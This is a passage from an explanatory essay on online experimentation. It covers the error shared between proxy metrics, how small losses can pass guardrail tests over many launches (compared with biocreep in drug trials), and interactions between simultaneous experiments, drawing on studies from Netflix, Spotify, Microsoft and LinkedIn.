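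Bibaut and colleagues examined 96 comparisons between a changed version and a baseline at Netflix, then recalculated the results as if each experiment had been smaller. With a million users per experiment, the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. The true effects were the same in both calculations, so the extra steepness came from error shared by the two metrics. Subtracting this error reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63%. However, they measured that bias against their own corrected estimate from the full experiments, so the test is better evidence that the correction is consistent across sample sizes than that it is accurate.

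The correction isn't always worth making when a company only wants to rank possible proxies. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026), a study from the online fashion retailer Zalando, compared 69 candidate metrics across 262 experiments. Candidates with more shared error also tended to be those whose true effects agreed more with profit (rank correlation 0.65), so removing the error discarded useful information. In simulations based on the same data, two candidates were ranked in the right order 82% of the time using uncorrected figures, but only 64% of the time using the most aggressive correction. Drift, however, depends on the sign and size of the covariance itself, and Provenzano agrees that the corrections are sound for estimating that covariance.

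The Zalando data also show how hard r is to measure. The experiments had a median of 2.25 million customers per group, yet only about a tenth of the variation in the estimated effects on profit was real, and the margin of error for that share included zero. By a rough calculation, if half of the variation in the estimates for T were real but only a tenth of the variation for Q, a company would need about 2,000 experiments before an r of −0.2 was two standard errors from zero. If half the variation were real for both metrics, 400 would be enough.

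### Three decision rules at Netflix

The Netflix study by Chou and colleagues, which led the company to change its decision rule, is one of the few to measure how much the choice of launch metric matters for a different metric. All 123 tests in the study involved changes meant to raise engagement, such as improvements to recommendation algorithms. Under the existing rule, Netflix launched the version with the largest significant gain in an established proxy metric. The first alternative was to use the same rule with a new proxy, which the team had built with the methods of Bibaut and colleagues. The second was to launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided that either proxy showed a significant gain.

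To avoid the winner's curse, the researchers randomly divided the users in each test into several parts. They chose the winning version using all but one part, measured the north star only in the part left out, and repeated this for each part. When they chose and measured on the same users, the either-proxy rule looked far better than the rule that used the new proxy alone. With separate users, the two rules were about equal, and both beat the existing rule.

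The either-proxy rule had an estimated improvement of 33%. The p-value was between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on the number of parts, which is slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, but Netflix judged that the possible gain outweighed the small downside of switching. By the time of publication, the company had computed the new metric for another 257 tests.

The three rules for choosing winners were applied to the same tests, and the choice of rule alone changed the total effect on another metric by an estimated third. This is good evidence that selecting on one metric has sizeable effects on others. It isn't evidence of harm to an ignored quality, because the second metric was the one Netflix cares about most. The calculation also assumes that launching one change doesn't alter the effect of another.

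### Does content quality fall when engagement rises?

The argument for a harmful drift depends on r being negative, and it may not be. If r is zero, 1,000 launches move Q by only about 1.6% in an unpredictable direction. If r is +0.2, Q improves by 5.6% even if no one tries to improve it. A model that better predicts what people are looking for could easily raise both the time they spend and their satisfaction with that time.

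Some business metrics rise together. In a Netflix programme of 15 tests with 50 changed versions, Chou found that changes that raised clicks also tended to raise plays, a later and more valuable step. The relationship was strong and barely changed when he split the users, so shared error can't explain it. The Zalando data also provide some evidence against a general clickbait pattern, since the metrics most closely tied to profit across customers tended to be tied to it across changes too (rank correlation 0.65).

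The evidence suggests that higher-quality content often gets less engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarized a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Many of them had found negative correlations between quality scores and engagement, often large ones, though not everywhere. The relationship was especially strong for reposts and other kinds of sharing, and some participants found it stronger for political and health content. Published research is consistent with these findings. One analysis of Twitter found that each additional moral-emotional word made a message 12% more likely to be shared.

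Most of this evidence compares posts rather than launches. If posts with high predicted engagement are worse on average, a launch that gives engagement more weight will probably lower quality, but the comparison has little bearing on a launch that makes videos load faster. The comparison also has a selection problem, which Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. When a feed ranks posts by both engagement and quality, a post with low predicted engagement gets in only if its quality score is high. Predicted engagement and quality can therefore look negatively related among the posts users see, even if they are unrelated among all posts.

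But in two comparisons, chronological feeds showed users more untrustworthy or abusive content than the normal ranked feeds did. In 2020, a chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Long-term users of Twitter's chronological feed saw about 8% more marginally abusive posts. The normal feeds in these studies also used quality signals, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement alone.

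Experiments that deliberately changed quality come closer to measuring the correlation in the formula. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active by most measures after a month and viewed about 0.4% more posts. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% three weeks later. Both effects eventually reversed, but over the length of a normal test, higher quality went with lower engagement. These are only two cases, and the companies chose them because they concerned quality, so they don't establish the average correlation across thousands of ordinary launches, and the r of −0.2 in the example remains an assumption.

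The sign of r can also depend on which metric a company selects on. An internal Facebook study found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with only one side. Selecting launches on this kind of engagement might therefore give a positive r for quality, even where selecting on total shares gives a negative one.

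There is a theoretical reason to expect r to fall as a product matures. Provenzano describes a view, from earlier work by Cunningham and Kim, that changes often improve one desirable outcome at the expense of another, even though users who have more of one tend to have more of the other. That is plausible for two qualities a company has long tried to improve together, because it will already have made most of the easy changes that help both, leaving mainly trade-offs. The reasoning doesn't extend to a quality that nobody has tried to improve, because many changes may still improve it along with other qualities.

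Even if r averaged zero across a feed's many qualities, individual qualities could still drift in a consistent direction. Each has its own correlation with the target, and some will be positive and some negative. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, an r of only 0.056 in either direction makes the directional part of the drift as large as the random part after 1,000 launches. A company would need around 5,000 experiments to detect a correlation that weak, even if half of the variation in both sets of estimates were real.

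## Losses too small for a single test to catch

Making an unwatched quality a guardrail metric may not stop it from drifting, because each test reliably detects only losses that are large compared with its standard error. Over hundreds of launches, smaller losses can add up to a large one.

### Two guardrail rules

A team can use a guardrail metric in two ways. It can run an inferiority test, which blocks a change if the metric shows statistically significant harm. Or it can run a non-inferiority test, which allows a launch only if the data rule out harm beyond a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, calls the two "philosophical opposites". An inconclusive result lets the change launch under the first rule but blocks it under the second.

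Suppose a test measures the guardrail metric with a standard error of 0.1%, and a change truly lowers the metric by 0.05%. Under the first rule, with the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the team blocks the change only if the estimated effect is below −0.196%. For that to happen, random error must push the estimate more than 1.46 standard errors below the true effect. This happens about 7% of the time, so about 93% of such changes pass.

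Under the second rule, with a margin of 0.3% and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, a change that lowers the metric by exactly 0.3% has a 2.5% chance of passing. The estimate minus 1.96 standard errors must stay above −0.3%, so with a standard error of 0.1%, the estimate must be above −0.104%. About 71% of changes with a true loss of 0.05% pass.

| True loss | Passes if harm is not significant | Passes if a 0.3% loss is ruled out |
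|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 85% |
| 0.05% | 93% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 52% |
| 0.2% | 48% | 17% |
| 0.3% | 15% | 2.5% |

After 200 launches that each lower the metric by 0.05%, the metric is at 0.9995²⁰⁰ = 0.905 of its starting value, a loss of about 9.5%. A platform would reach 200 launches by testing about 215 such changes under the first rule and about 284 under the second, so the stricter rule only slows the loss.

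To detect a loss of 0.05% with 80% power, the test would need a standard error of about 0.018%, which would require about 31 times as many users. A test that already includes 5% of a platform's users can't grow that much.

Even if the platform had enough users for a much larger test, running one would help only under the first rule. Under the non-inferiority rule with a 0.3% margin, that test would pass nearly every change that loses 0.05%, because it would clearly show that the loss is below the margin. These approvals don't count as errors, because the rule's error rate covers only changes whose losses reach the margin. If the margin were tightened to 0.05% with the original standard error, only 7% of completely harmless changes would pass.

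*Non-Inferiority Designs in A/B Testing* (Georgiev, 2017) warns about "cascading" losses of this kind. If a company runs five tests in a row with a margin of 2%, and each winner is 2% worse than the version it replaces, the company ends up about 10% down. At an error rate of 2.5%, five such changes in a row would all pass by chance about once in 100 million attempts. Losses well inside the margin are a more realistic danger. In the example with the 0.3% margin, changes that lose a little over 0.1% do the most damage per test, and nearly half of them pass.

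### Guardrails at Spotify and Airbnb

Spotify both blocks changes that significantly harm any metric and requires guardrail metrics to pass a non-inferiority test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a test of a change meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are a guardrail metric, so the test must rule out a drop in them larger than the margin. The experiment must also pass validity checks.

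According to Schultzberg, Spotify teams commonly start with inferiority tests, which require no margin and no extra users, and almost all move to non-inferiority tests within a year. Using the two together makes a difference when a test is large and the margin is wide, because the result can then show both that a loss is real and that it is within the margin. In the example above, the inferiority test adds nothing, because any estimate low enough to fail it (below −0.196%) also fails the non-inferiority test, which requires an estimate above −0.104%.

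Adding guardrail metrics makes a harmless change more likely to fail at least one test. If the change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent non-inferiority tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore recommend giving each test more power. With ten guardrail metrics and one success metric, each test needs about 98% power for the whole decision to have 80%, which takes roughly twice as many users. A team that can't get that many users could instead widen its margins by about 45%, but more small losses would then pass.

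Each inferiority test becomes less sensitive as the number of tests grows, because the company has to limit false alarms. In simulations by Schultzberg and colleagues, 14 tests for harm or for faults in the experiment share a total error rate of 5%, or 0.36% each. A test then blocks a change only if the estimate is at least about 2.7 standard errors below zero. A change with a true loss of half a standard error, like the 0.05% loss in the example, would pass almost 99% of the time. These corrections limit how often the company makes a wrong decision, but they don't limit the total loss it accepts.

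According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), Airbnb's system sends suspicious changes to the affected teams for discussion instead of blocking them. It flags a change if the estimated decline in a metric exceeds a threshold t. The test also has to be large enough that its standard error is below a set fraction of t, for example 0.8. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant decline, however small, leads to a review.

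With a standard error of 0.1%, the lowest threshold this allows is about 0.125%. That threshold would flag 23% of changes with a true loss of 0.05% and 11% of harmless changes. Airbnb flags about 25 experiments a month and eventually stops about five of them. If reviewers in this example also stopped one in five flagged changes, more than 95% of the changes that lose 0.05% would still launch.

Airbnb can also set a higher threshold for experiments that include a smaller share of users, so that they don't have to run longer. This is reasonable if the feature will only reach those users. But if everyone gets it after the test, a larger loss can pass because the test was small.

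Spotify reports a much higher rate of intervention. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) writes that guardrail metrics are compulsory on the company's platform and that 42% of experiments are rolled back after these metrics detect a regression. Elsewhere in the article, the 42% also includes changes that only failed to improve their target metric, so it isn't an exact count of the regressions that guardrails caught. Spotify also has a commercial interest because it sells the software. A count of detected losses can't show how many smaller losses went undetected. Rydberg warns that "small regressions compound". But the article also advises teams to set their guardrails at the smallest regression that is meaningful for the product, and repeated losses of 0.05% could easily all fall below that level.

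### Biocreep

Medical researchers have worried about the same problem, which they call biocreep, for more than twenty years. Once an effective treatment exists for a serious disease, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers test a new drug against the existing one. They may accept a slightly weaker drug if it is safer or easier to take. If each new drug is a little worse than the last and then becomes the comparator for the next trial, the series could end with a drug that doesn't work at all.

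Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often this would happen. Each series began with a trial of an effective drug against a placebo. Patients on the placebo suffered the event the drug was meant to prevent, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, each testing a new drug whose true effect was drawn at random from a bell curve. For a drug to be approved, its trial had to show, with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, that it kept at least half of the comparator's estimated effect. In the main simulations, an approved drug became the next comparator only if its estimated effect was also larger than the current comparator's.

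The simulation covered nine combinations of average quality and spread among the new drugs, with 1,000 series for each. Everson-Stewart and Emerson called a drug ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.10 times the drug's rate, and harmful if patients did worse on the drug than on the placebo. The table gives the range across the nine combinations when each trial stopped after 100 events:

| Condition | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
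|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 0–6.0% | 0–1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies randomly | 0–13.3% | 0–3.1% |
| The share who can benefit falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 0–16.3% | 0–4.9% |

Biocreep was therefore rare when each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial. Larger trials made it rarer still, and with 500 events, an ineffective drug was approved in no more than 1% of series under any combination. In one case, the new drugs were on average somewhat weaker than the first one, yet the median comparator was as good after the eleventh trial as at the start. When the share of patients who could benefit kept falling, larger trials gave much less protection, and an ineffective drug was still approved in up to 10.2% of series. When the analysis ignored the uncertainty in the comparator's estimated effect, an ineffective drug was approved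 in 48% of series and a harmful one in 36% in the worst case.

These low rates don't carry over directly to a ranking system. In the main simulations, every new drug came from the same pool, however weak the current comparator had become, so a later drug could easily undo an earlier loss. But a launch modifies the current version and usually keeps whatever earlier launches have lost. The simulations closest to this are those in which the new drugs were on average slightly weaker than the current comparator. For one combination, this raised the share of series in which an ineffective drug was approved from 0% to 23%, even with the correct analysis. Those trials were small, though, and the share of patients who could benefit was also falling. The simulation also counted only large failures, so a series that lost a third of the original benefit would not be counted in the table.

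Trials can also miss a loss because the two groups become too similar. If 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. The same could happen on a platform if people in the baseline group see the new version on a second device.

A paper on migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress*, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials against a placebo, not just on the latest comparison between two drugs. Georgiev similarly suggests occasionally testing the latest version of a page against one from several launches ago.

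### Is there any harm to pass on?

The 200-launch example assumes every change does harm. But most changes may not affect a given guardrail metric, and the gains from some launches may make up for the losses from others.

Some evidence from medicine supports this. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, found results for 63 registered trials and calculated that the new treatments were on average slightly better than those they were tested against. They concluded that a general decline was not imminent, although individual treatments could still be worse.

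The margins provide only modest protection. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, took the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulated how often a treatment that passes is worse than its comparator. If half of all new treatments are worse, an average of 36% of those that pass are worse. That figure rises to 52% if 69% of new treatments are worse, and to 68% if 84% are. So whether treatments decline depends mainly on what researchers choose to test. Neither study followed a chain of successive comparators.

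The best available figures for ranking changes are the Google ones from the previous section. They imply an average loss of at most 0.005% per change if the effects have a standard deviation of 0.05%. If the effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, and the standard error is still 0.1%, 200 launches under the first guardrail rule would lower the metric by about 0.6%, far less than 9.5%. Under the second rule, with the 0.3% margin, they would raise it by about 0.5%.

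The guardrails do much better here because the changes differ in their effects. When some changes lose 0.15% and others gain 0.1%, even a very imprecise test stops a larger share of the bad ones than of the good ones. There are no better changes to let through if every change loses exactly 0.05%.

Launches aren't a random sample of what teams test, however. In the previous section's example, choosing launches by a target metric lowered an unwatched quality by 5.6% over 1,000 launches. Suppose the company now makes that quality a guardrail metric and measures it with a standard error of 0.1%. The last column allows for lucky draws of users that raise both estimates at once:

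| Guardrail rule | Change after 1,000 launches, unrelated errors | Change after 1,000 launches, errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.6% | −5.6% |
| Block significant harm | −3.5% | −4.5% |
| Rule out a 0.3% loss | +1.7% | −0.4% |
| Rule out a 0.5% loss | −5.4% | −5.6% |

A non-inferiority test with a fairly narrow margin removes nearly all of the drift, even though it would pass most changes that lose 0.05%, but it also blocks between a tenth and a fifth of the company's launches. With a margin of 0.5%, the guardrail prevents almost no drift, because hardly any change produces an estimate low enough to fail. Inferiority tests, which Spotify's teams commonly start with, remove between a fifth and two fifths of the loss.

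The sceptic's reply also fails where most changes push a metric in the same direction. Companies may even choose non-inferiority tests for such changes. In one of Georgiev's examples, an online shop wants to stop making 360-degree product photos to save money, and would accept a decline of up to 4% in the share of visitors who buy something. That may well be a good trade, but a shop that makes many such cuts should expect sales to fall a little each time. Whether the savings are worth it depends on how much the shop values a sale, which the test doesn't measure.

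Measurements of processor use provide the clearest evidence that small losses are common. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports about 800 regressions a year on one of Meta's internal computing platforms. The median regression raised processor use by 0.048%, almost exactly the size of the loss in the 200-launch example. If all 800 were that size and Meta caught none of them, processor use would rise by about 47% in a year. The smallest tenth of the regressions added between 0.005% and 0.01% each and, if missed, would together have wasted around 4,000 servers.

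Meta can find such small regressions before release because it can send the same recorded requests to the old and new versions on nearly identical machines, and repeat this as often as needed. It can't measure a feed's effect on people this way, because the same people can't go through the same week twice with different feeds. Wang and colleagues count only regressions, so their figures don't show how much of the increase other changes would have offset.

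## Launches that change one another's effects

The reassuring argument assumes that effects add, but they may not when one change alters the effect of another. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) gives the example of two tests on the same advertisement, one that turns the text red and one that turns the background red. Either change might work well alone, but together they make the text unreadable.

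### Two good changes that are bad together

Suppose changes A and B each raise a metric by 2 points on their own, but lower it by 1 point when a user gets both:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0 | +2 |
| With A | +2 | −1 |

The separate effects add up to +4, but the actual effect of both together is −1, so the interaction is −5. A has an effect of +2 on a user who doesn't have B and −3 on a user who does.

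A platform that tests A and B at the same time, assigning users to each test independently, measures a mixture of those two values. If a share q of users has B, the measured effect of A is

(1 − q) × 2 + q × (−3) = 2 − 5q

and the same formula gives the measured effect of B:

| Share of users who have the other change | Measured effect of each change |
|---|---|
| None (the tests use separate users) | +2 |
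| 5% | +1.75 |
| 50% | −0.5 |
| 100% (the other change has already launched) | −3 |

If the platform gives each change to 5% of users, both tests show a gain of 1.75. Both changes launch, and the metric ends up 1 point below where it started. Only one user in 400 had both changes during the tests, so the combination barely affected the results. If the platform instead gives each change to half of its users, both tests show a loss of 0.5 and neither change launches. The platform avoids the 1-point loss but misses the 2 points it could have gained from launching either change alone.

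Each of these figures is the statistically correct average effect for the mix of users in the test, but that mix disappears once the company decides what to launch.

With half the users in each test, the two measured effects add up to −1, the true effect of launching both, because each test picks up half of the interaction. With 5% of users in each test, each picks up only a twentieth, so the sum of +3.5 leaves out most of the interaction. The measured effects also add up to the true total for any number of changes tested on half the users, provided that only pairs of changes interact and the company launches all of them.

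Keeping the two tests apart makes the problem worse, because no user sees both changes during testing. A company that tests two changes on separate groups of users, finds that both succeed, and releases both has "no idea what will happen", according to Lukas Vermeer's blog, which describes experiments at the online printing company Vista. The blog also points out that a conflict between two changes exists whether or not anyone tests them. If two overlapping tests each give their change to half the users, a quarter of users are exposed to the conflict, while releasing both changes untested exposes everyone.

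### One launch after another

The harm in this example depends on testing both changes before launching either. If the platform tests A first, it finds a gain of 2 and launches A. It then tests B against a baseline that includes A, finds a loss of 3 and rejects B, so the metric stays at +2.

Interactions don't upset the simple arithmetic of testing changes strictly one after another: the true effects of the steps still add up exactly to the total. For two launches, writing f for the value of the metric:

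f(A and B) − f(neither) = [f(A) − f(neither)] + [f(A and B) − f(A)]

The two f(A) terms cancel. With 1,000 launches, all the intermediate values cancel in the same way, however strongly the changes interact. This also applies to qualities nobody watches, so interactions can't explain away a long series of small losses or add a hidden loss to their total.

What they can do is change the contribution of older launches. Suppose A launches with a gain of 2, and the platform later tests a third change, C:

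| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0 | +4 |
| With A | +2 | +3 |

With A in the baseline, C adds 1 point, so it launches too, bringing the total gain to 3 points. But C alone would give a gain of 4, so A now lowers the total by 1 point. The launch record still lists A as a gain of 2, and nobody has a reason to test it again. An exception is Meta, which re-tested six live ranking terms at Instagram. A later boost can also overwhelm an older demotion, as happened in Facebook's feed.

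The final version can also depend on the order of the tests. With the original A and B, whichever change is tested first launches and blocks the other. If B alone were worth only +1, and both together were still worth −1, the metric would end at +2 if A were tested first and at +1 if B were. After B launched, adding A would lower the metric by 2, so A would fail its test. Replacing B with A would gain a point, but a team that only tests additions to the current baseline won't discover this.

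Most platforms combine the two patterns. Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley report in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery* that companies release the results of their tests in monthly or quarterly batches. Changes in the same batch may have been tested at the same time, as A and B were, while changes in later batches are tested against a baseline that includes the earlier ones. Testing the whole batch against the old version would show whether its changes work together.

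### When both changes affect the ranking

Spotify's *What are Metric Interaction Effects?* reports that detectable interactions are rare between experiments on different parts of a product and more likely between experiments that change the same thing, such as two tests that both modify the ranking of the home feed. Spotify can assign such experiments to separate users, which keeps them from affecting each other's results but leaves the combination untested.

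Changes to ranking weights can interact through arithmetic alone. Take Juan's feed again, with a weight of 1 for likes, and consider raising the comment weight from 2 to 6 and the share weight from 5 to 9. The table shows which post comes first and the two scores:

| | Share weight 5 | Share weight 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Comment weight 2 | Running video (0.34 to 0.25) | Running video (0.42 to 0.29) |
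| Comment weight 6 | Milky Way article (0.45 to 0.42) | Running video (0.50 to 0.49) |

The new share weight alone doesn't change the order of Juan's feed, but it undoes the switch that the higher comment weight causes. A team that tested the share weight before the comment weight launched would not have seen this effect. Across millions of users and posts, many such reversals will offset one another, so it takes experiments to measure the size of the average interaction.

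Ye, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deep-Learning-Based Causal Inference for Large-Scale Combinatorial Experiments*, had data from an experiment that covered every combination of three ranking changes. One of the largest short-video platforms had changed the recommendation algorithms on three of its pages, and in January 2021 it tested all eight combinations on the same population because its engineers wanted to know what they were losing by testing each change independently. The analysis used about 2.07 million users, or roughly 258,000 for each combination:

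| Pages with the new algorithm | Relative effect on screen time | Sum of the separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | +0.758% | |
| Live | −0.267% | |
| For You | +1.091% | |
| Discover and Live | +0.689% | +0.491% |
| Discover and For You | +2.299% | +1.849% |
| Live and For You | +1.387% | +0.824% |
| All three | +2.121% | +1.582% |

Every combination did better than the sum of its parts, but the averages don't establish that the effects interact. The significance levels in a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Deep Learning Based Casual Inference with Combinatorial A/B Tests on Large-Scale Platforms*, imply that each effect has a standard error of around 0.37%. The gap between 2.121% and 1.582% then has a standard error of about 0.74%, which is larger than the gap itself. The four gaps also share one baseline group, so an unlucky draw of users there would push all of them in the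 same direction. Ye and colleagues nonetheless conclude that platform managers are wrong in their usual assumption that effects add, and *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025), which reuses the data, treats the interactions as demonstrated.

Ye and colleagues also divided users into 1,254 subgroups and found large differences between the combined effects and the sums of the separate effects. But random error in such small groups would produce differences even if the true effects added exactly. The managers' simple rule of launching each change with a significant gain of its own would also have worked in this case. They would have launched the Discover and For You changes, which was the best of the eight combinations.

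### Microsoft's search for interactions

Microsoft looked for interactions on a much larger scale, in four major products that each run hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. Their product group doesn't isolate tests from one another, so any interactions could appear. For each product, the analysts took every pair of tests running on a single day. They compared one test's effect among users in the other test's baseline group with its effect among users who had the other change. For A and B, this would mean comparing +2 with −3.

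A chi-square test of the difference gave a p-value for each pair of tests and each metric, hundreds of thousands in all. If no tests interact, 5% of these p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance, 0.1% below 0.001, and so on. The results for all four products came very close to this pattern. The analysts then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to pick out results too extreme to attribute to chance among a large number of them. It detected no interactions in three products, and in the fourth it detected them in 0.002% of the combinations of a pair and a metric.

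The analysts checked the detected cases by hand and found none in which a change had a significant effect in one direction without the other change and a significant effect in the opposite direction with it. Either both effects had the same direction and differed in size, or one of them wasn't significant. A pair like A and B, where two gains turn into a loss, therefore seems to be very rare at Microsoft.

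Other companies report much the same. Vista built dashboards to detect interactions and had found none when Vermeer wrote about them. Vermeer (2023), in *How To Run Many Tests At Once*, tells other experimenters that worrying about interactions does more damage than the interactions themselves, because it slows testing and undermines trust in the results. Microsoft mentions similar experience at Meta, citing a post from Statsig, a company that sells testing software. However, that post, *Embracing overlapping A/B tests and the danger of isolating experiments*, gives two new ranking algorithms as an example of tests that can't overlap, since one user can't have both.

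Microsoft acknowledges that the main weakness of its analysis is that it might well have missed small differences. If a change had an effect of 10% among one group of users and 11% among the other, the p-value might have been too high, or a low one might have been lost among those that arise by chance. Microsoft considers this acceptable because most of its tests are meant to decide whether to ship a feature, and a gain of 10% leads to the same decision as a gain of 11%. That is reasonable for a single launch, but it doesn't show that the combined effect of a thousand launches equals the sum of their separate effects.

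Microsoft didn't publish its standard errors, but the online shop in Larsen and colleagues' example gives a rough idea of what such an analysis can detect. With 10 million visitors divided equally among the four combinations of two tests, an estimated interaction would have a standard error of about 0.6% of average spending, twice the standard error for either change's own effect. To stand out among 300,000 p-values, an interaction would need to be more than five standard errors from zero, or about 3% of average spending. Smaller interactions can be detected in metrics that vary less between users, but successful launches often move a headline metric by only a few hundredths of a percent.

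### Half a million pairs

A thousand launches make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If the average interaction were −0.00001%, the interactions would total about −5%.

An analysis like Microsoft's couldn't rule this out. Even with 100,000 pairs, the shop's average estimated interaction would have a standard error of about 0.002%, nearly 200 times the size of the effect in question. The overall pattern of p-values isn't sensitive enough either. If the shop's true interactions were typically 0.06%, a tenth of the standard error for a single pair, 5.1% of the p-values would fall below 0.05 instead of 5%.

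The calculation shows a limit on what anyone can learn from the data, but it is not evidence that the loss exists. The figure of −0.00001% is invented, and the data would fit +0.00001% equally well, which would make the total a gain of 5%. If interactions of that size were positive or negative at random, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.007% (0.00001% × √499,500). There is some reason to expect the average interaction to be negative for a target metric, since two changes may compete for the same extra visits, but this does not show how large the average is.

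An average this small depends on whether "no interaction" means that effects add or that they multiply. Vermeer combined gains of 5% and 10% by multiplying on the blog, which gives 15.5%, and by adding in the slides, which gives 15%. If effects multiply, two changes that each raise visits by 0.03% raise them together by 0.060009%, and under the definition used here the extra 0.000009% is a positive interaction. Over 1,000 such launches, this compounding raises the total from 30% to 35%. The hypothetical loss of 5% is about as large as this difference between adding and multiplying.

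Much of that loss would also show up in the measured effects. Suppose the company launches the 1,000 changes in four quarterly batches of 250 and tests all the changes in a batch at the same time. Only 124,500 pairs, about a quarter of the total, are then in the same batch. In the other pairs, the later change is tested with the earlier one already in the baseline, so its measured effect includes the interaction. At −0.00001% per pair, the interactions within batches total about −1.2%, and tests that give each change to 5% of users pick up a tenth of that. The sum of the measured effects would be too high by about 1.1 percentage points, rather than 5.

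### Multi-Experiment Analysis at LinkedIn

A team that suspects an interaction between two tests can analyse them jointly. Hosseini (2026), in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, describes how LinkedIn does this for tests that different teams started independently. One complication is that many users assigned to a test never reach the page or feature it changes. Those who do are said to trigger the test. The analysis has four steps:

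1. Sort users by which tests they triggered: only the first, only the second, or both. Leave out users who triggered neither, because the changes can't affect them.
2. Within each group, compare users who had the combination of interest with users who had the baseline versions. For people who triggered only one test, only that test's change matters.
3. Average these differences, giving each group a weight in proportion to its size.
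4. Repeat the calculation for other combinations, or assume that one change will launch and calculate what the other adds to it.

In one of Hosseini's simulations, the first change has an effect of +3 and the second +4, with an interaction of −10, so the combined effect on a user who gets both is −3. Thirty percent of users trigger each test, independently of the other, so 21% trigger only the first, 21% only the second, and 9% both. Among the 51% who trigger at least one test, the average effect of launching both changes is (21 × 3 + 21 × 4 − 9 × 3) / 51 = +2.35. When half of the users who trigger each test get its change, ordinary separate analyses give +1.5 for the first change and +2.5 for the second.

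The method works only if neither test affects who triggers the other. This condition failed for two LinkedIn notification tests. In the first test's baseline group, 96% of users never triggered the second test, compared with 79% of users who got the first test's new version. LinkedIn's software checks this condition automatically and raised a warning in about 4% of the documented analyses.

The main real example is a LinkedIn page that leads to paid subscriptions. One test compared five versions of a piece of text and another compared three page layouts, and 58.5% of the users in the analysis triggered both. In separate analyses, the best text raised the conversion rate by 36.9% and the best layout raised it by 26.2%. The joint analysis found that the same layout raised conversions by 48.6% with the existing text. The 26.2% figure is an average over all five texts, but all users would see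 the same text once LinkedIn chose one. The best text and best layout together raised conversions by 96%, and the team launched both.

The separate analyses had already led to the same text and layout, although Hosseini argues that the team couldn't have identified this combination from them. The joint analysis added evidence that the two worked well together and a better estimate of their combined gain. The published figures have no margins of error, so it is hard to say how precise that estimate was.

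Hosseini also uses the simulation to argue that separate tests, and even tests run one after another, can lead a company to the worst combination. Both approaches launch both changes, whose average effect of +2.35 looks worse than +4 for the second change alone or +3 for the first. But these averages cover only the affected users, who make up 51% of all users when both changes launch and 30% when either launches alone. Averaged over all users, the effect is 1.2 points for both changes together, 1.2 for the second alone and 0.9 for the first alone. Adding the second change to the first was therefore an improvement, as the rule for sequential launches requires. The joint analysis is still useful because it identifies the 9% of users who are worse off with both changes. Giving them only the second change would raise the overall average to 1.83.

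LinkedIn has run hundreds of these analyses. In an audit of about 50 documented ones, 80–85% had changed or informed a decision. This is weak evidence of how common interactions are, since teams request the analysis when they suspect one or can't explain a result. Hosseini agrees that most interactions are small. The method also requires users who don't have each change, so it can't measure how a new change interacts with one that everybody received two years ago, unless the company kept a holdout. Hosseini recommends analysing only two or three tests together, because the number of combinations grows quickly.

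### The case for taking interactions more seriously

In December 2018, 34 experts from 13 organizations, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, met to discuss the main challenges of large-scale testing. Their report, *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), included the question of how to handle interactions among hundreds of simultaneous experiments. LinkedIn's engineers had already described two tests that each improved the subject lines of different emails. The emails competed for the same readers' attention, so each change would have shown a larger gain if the tests had run on separate users.

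Abbasi and colleagues provide the main evidence that interactions are common. They studied 27 important experiments over four months at a large e-commerce company, using nearly 1.8 billion visits by more than 50 million people. For each experiment, they used a machine-learning method to estimate whether its effect changed when people also encountered any of the 50 experiments that overlapped with it most. On average, 21.4% of these overlapping experiments had a statistically significant interaction, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In 68% of the experiments studied, the ordinary estimate was positive, but the estimate adjusted for other changes was negative or indistinguishable from zero. The reverse happened in 14%.

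These results conflict with Microsoft's less than they seem to. Four months of visits can reveal much smaller interactions than one day can. Abbasi and colleagues also used the ordinary 5% threshold for each comparison, while Microsoft looked only for results that stood out among hundreds of thousands. There may well be many interactions, very few of them large enough to reverse a decision.

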